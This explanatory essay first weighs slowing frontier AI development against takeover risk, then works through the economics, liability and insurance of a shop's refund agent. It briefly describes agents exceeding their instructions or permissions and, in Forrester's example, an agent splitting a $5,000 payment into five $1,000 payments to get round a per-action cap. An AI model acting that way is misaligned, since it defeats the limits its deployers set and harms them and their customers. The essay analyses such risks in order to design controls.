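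The scenario's ceiling is a hazard of about 4.9% a month for three companies together. To meet it, safety knowledge must reduce the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, or 5.8 halvings. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety research, which makes about 17.2 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. Let $a$ be the true productivity as a fraction of the fitted value. Both promises can hold only if

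$$a\ge\frac{17.2}{30}\approx 0.57$$

If safety research is less productive than that, no rule makes it possible to keep both promises, because a laboratory that slows, pauses or reorders its research still has to produce the same knowledge in the same 30 months.

Gan also finds a policy that works when $a$ is at least 0.69. The laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows the development schedule it would have followed at full speed, but a year later. Because its computing power has quadrupled, development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. With $a$ at 0.69, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy works.

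These figures aren't forecasts. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%. The ceiling alone would still allow a large risk, since a hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan's policy protects mainly by keeping the hazard far below the ceiling for most of that time.

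Slowing down can increase the risk. Each step to a stronger model carries some danger, and so does each month that a dangerous model is in operation. A slower laboratory takes the same steps but spends more months with dangerous models. If safety research achieved nothing, the compute floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A research lag of 21 months would raise it by 16.8 points, because it delays the laboratory most when its models are most dangerous.

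Amodei's wait of two or three months is a short version of the 21-month research lag, so its effect, whether helpful or harmful, would presumably be much smaller. Gan also tested the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. The lag's effect ranged from a 36-point fall in the chance of catastrophe to a 12-point rise. Compute floors and the pause with safety research each lowered that chance by at least 15 points under all ten sets. These results favour the Californian cap on research computing over a waiting period alone, provided that the freed computing power goes to safety.

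### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. Karpf objects to relying on the AI industry to restrain itself, however sincere its leaders are, but not to regulation.

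A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier is a poor way to protect a leading company. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader eventually holds back. Mandatory tests and audits could more plausibly lead to regulatory capture, because a rich company can afford them more easily than a smaller one close behind. High thresholds, such as the $1 billion in California's bill, exempt most small companies but not a challenger that has just crossed the threshold.

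### Foreign rivals

A country that slows alone could lose its lead. Parekh relays Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. Amodei therefore rejects a pause and wants to combine pacing with export controls and talks with China. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, the United States would resume research but go as slowly as it could without losing.

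They disagree largely about how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, staying under the risk ceiling requires a delay of one year at the fitted productivity, about two years at half that productivity, and more than four at a quarter. Amodei's plan could work in the first case. In the other two, the United States would need to either reach an agreement with China or accept more risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their model might also apply to competition between the two countries. If so, an agreement would depend heavily on verification, which is presumably harder to arrange between rival governments than between companies in one country.

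### Lost benefits

Slowing AI development also harms people it could have helped sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Gan estimates that under the policy that works at a productivity of 0.69, customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They would lose all of the value over the first two years, because they get nothing until development is complete. Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss. If regulators could be sure that this research was at least as productive as the fitted value, the least restrictive version of the policy would reduce the value to customers by only 4.1% over five years.

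If the risk at full speed is 75%, either sacrifice looks small. If the risk is 5%, giving up 13% of five years' services to avoid it is not worthwhile for someone who cares only about those five years. But an irreversible catastrophe would also destroy everything afterwards, so the case for delay depends heavily on how much people value the longer future.

### Whether companies would use the time

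Amodei concedes that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries researchers. He argues that current models offer much more to study.

Anthropic's delay gives some idea of how companies might use one. Parekh reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. OpenAI used its pauses in 2026 to strengthen containment and monitoring. These are real improvements, but the number of issues fixed doesn't measure how much the risk of catastrophe fell.

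A rule could require developers to show safety results instead of imposing a delay. Amodei's proposal to block models that lack matching safety gains does this, and so does a risk ceiling. But someone would have to measure safety well enough to justify refusing a model, and the company would have a strong incentive to dispute the measurement.

### Enforcing a slowdown

A slowdown needs enforcement capacity too. An inspector enforcing a waiting period has to determine which model researchers are using and whether they are improving capabilities or doing permitted safety work. Gan notes that outsiders can detect large-scale computing and distinguish training from serving customers, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research. A company could therefore break the rule by labelling its capability research as safety research.

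Someone must also be able to punish a violation. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if one firm cheats, its rival starts to race. That threat can deter cheating without a government, but only at certain levels of risk, and carrying it out also harms everyone else.

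In one respect, a slowdown would be easier to enforce than rules on the use of agents, because inspectors would have only a few developers to watch. But it would not stop deployers from giving more money or access to the agents they already use.

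## Deployment decisions when enforcement is limited

A shop can decide what its own refund agent may do, even though it can't control the pace of AI development or how many inspectors its government employs. It has five main options and can combine several of them.

| Option | Best when |
|---|---|
| Wait | A mistake could do serious, permanent harm that neither people nor software could prevent, and delay costs little |
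| Deploy with review | People can check the work for less than it costs to do it, and there are enough of them for the volume |
| Restrict the agent to capped or reversible actions | Most of the value comes from small cases, and the company can tell in advance how much harm an action could do |
| Build controls first | A single mistake could be ruinous, but software could block it |
| Deploy and accept the risk | Mistakes are small and easy to correct, and the deployer pays for them |

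Waiting to deploy makes most sense when a company can't separate the dangerous part of a job from the rest. A shop can automate refunds of up to $100 and leave larger ones to its clerks, but a hospital can't make an agent that adjusts patients' medication safe by limiting it to small changes, because even a small change can kill someone.

Restricting an agent can remove much of its value. The Forrester article *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes products that take over an agent's planning and hand it only approved steps. The company gains control but loses the agent's ability to plan, which may be why it bought the agent. This loss matters more for an agent that has to work out why a supplier's deliveries keep arriving late than for one that handles refunds, where the steps hardly vary.

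### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration. The refund agent makes 5,000 decisions a day, each worth $3 to the shop, mostly in saved clerk time. It gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs $200. A reviewer costs $400 a day, checks 300 cases and catches 80% of the errors in them. The shop can rank refunds by risk, and the riskiest 20% contain 70% of the errors.

If $N$ is the number of decisions, $v$ the value of each, $R$ the number of reviewers, $w$ their daily cost, $e$ the error rate, $s$ the share of errors that reach a reviewer, $r$ the share of those that the reviewer catches and $L$ the cost of an error, the daily profit is

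$$Nv-wR-Ne(1-sr)L$$

| | No review | Review everything | Review the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the decisions | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost of reviewers | $0 | $6,800 (17 people) | $1,600 (4 people) |
| Errors that get through | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| Cost of those errors | $10,000 | $2,000 | $4,400 |
| Daily profit | $5,000 | $6,200 | $9,000 |

Reviewing everything prevents the most errors, but targeted review is more profitable. The 13 extra reviewers cost $5,200 a day and prevent only 12 more errors, worth $2,400.

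The 80% catch rate is optimistic, because people usually caught far fewer mistakes in the experiments on human review. At a 40% catch rate, targeted review would still earn $6,200 a day, but reviewing everything would earn only $2,200, less than no review. Full review is better than none only if reviewers catch more than 68% of errors, while the threshold for targeted review is only 23%.

### A rare, very large loss

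Now suppose one action in 100,000 loses $2 million, perhaps because the agent releases a whole batch of payments by mistake. At 5,000 actions a day, this happens about once every 20 days, so the expected loss is $100,000 a day. The shop's daily profit of $9,000 with targeted review then becomes an expected daily loss of $91,000.

Reviewers can't solve this problem, because even if every such action reached them and they caught 80%, the remaining expected loss would be $20,000 a day, more than twice the profit. But if software caps each action at $10,000, the expected loss falls to $500 a day.

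| Change to the shop with targeted review | Gain per day | Daily profit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −$91,000 |
| Halve the error rate | $2,200 | −$88,800 |
| Cap each action at $10,000 | $99,500 | $8,500 |

Enforcement is the limiting factor for this shop. A sensible owner wouldn't deploy the agent without the cap, however good it became at ordinary refunds. If a better model also made the $2 million mistake half as often, the shop would save another $50,000 a day but still expect to lose $38,800 a day. The cap is probably cheaper than a better model. If it cost $200,000 to build, the resulting profits would cover that in 24 days.

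A well-known weakness of capping each action is that the total remains unlimited. In Forrester's example, an agent with a $1,000 limit receives a request to pay $5,000 and makes five payments of $1,000. In the same way, 200 payments of $10,000 would lose the shop its $2 million. One remedy Forrester describes is to tie each payment to an invoice number and allow only one payment per number. A shop could do the same with order numbers.

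It could also limit the daily total, but that alone would be a loose control. If the average refund is $50, normal refunds total at most $250,000 a day. A daily limit of $300,000 would rarely interrupt them, but a faulty agent could still pay out $300,000 before being stopped, so an hourly limit would be tighter.

### When enforcement is not the limit

The result depends on the $2 million loss. Suppose the shop's payment company already refuses any refund over $500, so the large mistake can't happen. The $10,000 cap is then worth nothing, and perfect reviewers would catch only seven more errors in the riskiest 20%, worth $1,400. Halving the error rate still gains $2,200 a day, so in this case reliability matters more than either kind of enforcement.

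But the agent already makes money, so deployment may not be limited by either. Suppose the agent can reach only half of the shop's orders because the rest are in an old database. Connecting that database would add 5,000 decisions and roughly $9,000 a day, so integration is what limits deployment.

Deployers can use the same method to test the enforcement claim on their own agents. The example can't show how many deployers would find that enforcement is the limiting factor, because that depends on how many agents can cause a loss far larger than their daily value.

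### When volume doubles and review staff do not

Suppose the agent now makes 10,000 decisions a day. The riskiest 20% is 2,000 cases, but the four reviewers can check only 1,200. If they check a random 1,200 of the 2,000 and the shop pays the rest unreviewed, this happens (leaving out the rare large loss):

| | 5,000 decisions, 4 reviewers | 10,000 decisions, 4 reviewers | 10,000 decisions, 7 reviewers |
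|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that get through | 22 | 66 | 44 |
| Daily profit | $9,000 | about $15,100 | $18,400 |

With four reviewers, volume doubles but missed errors triple. Profit still rises by about two thirds, so a manager who watches profit would see nothing wrong. Adding three reviewers would cost $1,200 a day and prevent errors that cost about $4,500.

The shop could instead make customers wait until their cases are reviewed. The queue would grow by 800 cases a day, and after five days it would hold more than three days' work. The reviewers could also rush, but if they checked all 2,000 cases and caught only half the errors, 65 errors would get through, about as many as when they skip cases.

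A safer rule is to let the agent's workload grow only as fast as the capacity to check its work. A lower cap on automatic refunds can also help, because it reduces the money lost when an error goes unreviewed.

### Legal duties that remain with the deployer

The example assumes that the shop pays the full $200 for each error. Suppose customers bear $150 of that, because many errors are refunds that the agent wrongly refuses. The shop would then earn $12,500 a day without review and $12,300 with targeted review. Dismissing its reviewers would earn it $200 more a day but raise its customers' daily losses from $3,300 to $7,500. One purpose of liability law is to make the shop pay for these losses, so that it has a reason to prevent them.

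The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, uses a refund agent as an example in its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). According to the guidance, a business is responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The business could have to compensate customers and pay a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA expects someone with appropriate experience to review the agent's exchanges with customers regularly and the business to fix problems quickly, but it doesn't specify what share of cases to review.

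The shop's calculation gives all errors equal weight, although consumer law distinguishes between them. If the agent pays an undeserved refund, the shop loses money, but if it refuses a refund for faulty goods, the shop may break the law. Telling the agent to refuse doubtful claims could therefore appear to save money while increasing the shop's legal risk.

A California law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Air Canada had tried a similar argument, calling its chatbot a "separate legal entity", according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

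California's law may change few outcomes. According to the legislature's analysis, nobody had yet tested the autonomy defence in court. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, and the company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or shares the blame with others.

A company probably can't show that harm was unforeseeable just because its agent is unpredictable. Blycha and colleagues argue that courts ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. After so many published incidents, deployers should know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Jorge Monroy of Verdict Insight Partners warns that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document their controls.

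A warning label may not help much either. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. That case concerned a developer's own product, but a shop whose agent misstates its returns policy would also have trouble defending itself with a note that AI can make mistakes.

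The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on how an AI system is used. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, so the ordinary rules apply to them. Agents that deal with the public have been subject to transparency rules since August 2026. If an agent performs a high-risk task, such as sorting job applications, the European Commission's *Article 26* will also require its deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the agent, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it will have to suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

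Sometimes the supplier of an AI system will share liability for the harm it causes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, and applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It makes manufacturers and some other companies liable for defective products even if they weren't at fault, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. But it covers harms such as injury and property damage, so it probably won't cover a wrongly refused refund. American courts may also hold suppliers responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Blycha and colleagues cite, a court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent.

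A deployer that wants the developer to pay for a loss will need good records. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes a likely dispute in which the deployer blames the developer, and the developer replies that the deployer set up the agent badly or gave it too much access. A log of the agent's permissions on the day of the loss could settle much of this dispute.

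### What insurers cover

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they might cover losses it caused. Insurers call this "silent AI". They are uneasy about it because AI can repeat one error thousands of times before anyone notices, and because they have few past losses on which to base a price (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that lawyers will probably dispute for years. In July, the executive who helped write the exclusions didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer told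 the magazine that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI risk because a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive.

Some exclusions go further. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering directors' decisions and professional errors. According to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, some insurers have written their own exclusions that name autonomous agents, and a presenter at an industry event warned that such wording could exclude any loss in which AI played a role.

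A shop therefore has to check each policy against the losses its agent could cause:

| Loss | Policy that might apply | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a false and damaging statement about a customer | General liability | The new exclusion for generative AI |
| A hacker takes over the agent | Cyber | Possible exclusions for events that hit many companies at once |
| The agent uses its normal access to pay $2 million by mistake | Cyber or professional liability | No hack took place, or the policy excludes AI |

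The $2 million mistake is the hardest of these to insure because cyber policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorised access. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber insurers are clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. But some may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

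Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialist policies for particular AI risks, such as a model performing worse than promised. It is less certain that other insurers will cover AI risks. Rosanes reports research by the broker Willis, which found that professional liability insurers were moving during 2025 from not mentioning AI in their policies to either covering it explicitly or adding absolute exclusions.

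*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from policies that weren't designed for them. AIUC insures agents, so it benefits if companies worry about gaps in their ordinary policies. The report also argues that agents are becoming harder to insure, because their capability seems to be growing faster than their reliability and many of them depend on the same few models. Shared models are a problem because insurers rely on most of their customers not having losses at the same time.

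Insurance can't replace the cap in the example. An insurer has to charge at least what it expects to pay out, which is about $180,000 a year with the cap and $36.5 million a year ($100,000 a day) without it. The 22 ordinary errors a day are no easier to insure, because they are a predictable running cost.

### Controls as an advantage

Good controls may make insurance cheaper or easier to get. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that insurers should ask what authority a company has given its agent, who must approve its actions and which systems it can change. The same model might be a small risk when it drafts emails and a large one when it can make payments. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports early signs that insurers consider a company's AI practices when deciding whether to offer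 cover. IAPP expects standard approaches to take some time, so a company with good controls may not get a discount yet.

A larger advantage is that controls can make an agent worth using at all. In the example, a shop with a cap earns $8,500 a day from a job that a careful competitor without one would have to leave to clerks. A less careful competitor might use the agent without a cap. With a loss once every 20 days on average, it has a 22% chance of having none in its first 30 days. During that time it will look like the better business, because it didn't pay for a cap. Companies also gain little from careful review when customers bear most of the cost of errors. The case for controls as an advantage is therefore strongest where liability is strict or where a single error could ruin the deployer.

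### The cost of delay

Managers often consider waiting for a better model. Suppose the shop could deploy today with the cap and targeted review, but expects a model with half the error rate in 120 days. Waiting would cost 120 days of profit, about $1 million. The better model would add $2,200 a day whether or not the shop had started with the older one. So the shop should start now and switch later, unless switching would cost more than about $1 million.

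If the cap isn't ready, however, deploying without it for those 120 days would lose the shop an expected $10.9 million. Waiting for a control can therefore make sense even when waiting for a slightly better model doesn't. Meanwhile, the shop could use an agent for a smaller job, such as preparing refunds for clerks to approve.

### Staff who use agents anyway

If a company bans agents, its employees may use them secretly. Blycha and colleagues believe this already happens inside most organisations and that directors often don't know about it. They add that directors have a duty to stay informed, so ignorance may not protect them. They offer no figures, but their view is consistent with the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, in which most organisations had found agents they hadn't known about.

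An approved agent with limits and logs may be safer than a ban that people ignore. This argument is strongest for work that an employee can do with a personal account, such as summarising documents or answering email. It is weaker for refunds, because an agent can't pay anyone without access to the shop's payment system. The shop can withhold that access, so it doesn't have to deploy a refund agent just to stop employees from secretly using their own.

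### Models that disappear and rules that change

A deployer can lose access to its model through no fault of its own, as customers of Anthropic's two most advanced models did for 19 days in June 2026. If the refund agent stopped for that long, the shop would lose about $160,000 in profit. The backlog would be a bigger problem. Even if the four reviewers could decide refunds from scratch as fast as they check them, they would handle only 1,200 of the 5,000 that arrive each day, leaving about 72,000 customers waiting after 19 days.

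The shop can test a second supplier's model on its own refunds before it needs to switch. It should also keep the caps and permissions in its own software, because a limit written only in one model's instructions may not work with another. Routine refunds may not need one of the most advanced models, and the June order didn't affect older ones.

Rules can also change after a company has spent money to comply. Companies that had prepared on time for the EU's high-risk duties paid for compliance 16 months earlier than they had to. But the amendment that postponed those duties also banned further uses of AI, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Companies therefore can't assume that changes will always loosen the rules. In the United States, senators from both parties want to make developers and users of advanced AI liable for its misuse, with civil and criminal penalties,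 according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

This uncertainty is a good reason to spend first on controls that would be useful under almost any rule. Logs help the shop find its own errors, and they would also help it answer the CMA, defend a lawsuit or make an insurance claim. A working stop button is similarly useful. Documents that only one law requires can wait until its date is firm, as long as the shop leaves enough time to write them.

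### When to widen or withdraw an agent's authority

Before an agent starts work, the company should decide which observations would justify giving it more or less authority. Otherwise the company will be tempted to explain away bad results from an agent that saves money. The thresholds below are for the example shop, and other deployers would need to set their own.

| What the shop observes | Widen authority one step if | Narrow or suspend it if |
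|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | It stays at 1% or less for 20 working days | It exceeds 2% |
| Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch | At least 80% | Less than 60% |
| Review queue | Reviewers clear it every day | Cases wait more than two days |
| Practice stops | The agent stops within five minutes every time | It fails to stop |
| Records | Staff can trace every payment to a rule and a responsible person | They can't trace a payment |
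| Actions beyond the agent's permissions | None | Any action succeeds |

With the cap and targeted review, the shop stops making money at an error rate of about 2.9%, so a 2% threshold gives it time to react. To know the overall rate, it must check some of the refunds that normally go unreviewed, which contain 30% of the errors. The four reviewers have time for 200 more cases a day. A random sample of 100 unreviewed refunds a day would total 2,000 in 20 working days and include seven or eight errors at the normal rate. Finding 20 would mean that the agent had become less reliable or the risk ranking had stopped working.

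A shop might widen an AI agent's authority by one step by raising its limit for automatic refunds from $100 to $150. Each step is more dangerous the longer staff take to notice a fault and stop the agent. If the agent pays out $25,000 an hour and staff need two hours to stop it, the shop could lose up to $50,000. If they needed only one hour, the shop could let the agent spend twice as much per hour with the same amount at risk.

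When an agent gets a new model, tool or task, the shop should return it to its earlier limits, because its record comes from the old set-up. A new task may also bring new legal duties, which the shop should check before the agent starts.

Someone also has to be able to act on these observations. IAPP warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove a company has oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Any reviewer should be able to suspend the agent without waiting for a committee, because a needless pause costs the shop only a few hours' profit. Raising a limit is less urgent and can wait for a second person's approval.

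A good record can justify a higher refund limit, but it can't show that the $10,000 cap is unnecessary. If $n$ independent actions pass without a failure, the shop can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. At 5,000 actions a day without the cap, the failure rate would have to be below one in 20 million to keep the expected loss from the $2 million mistake under $500 a day. Establishing that would take 60 million actions without a failure, or about 33 years.
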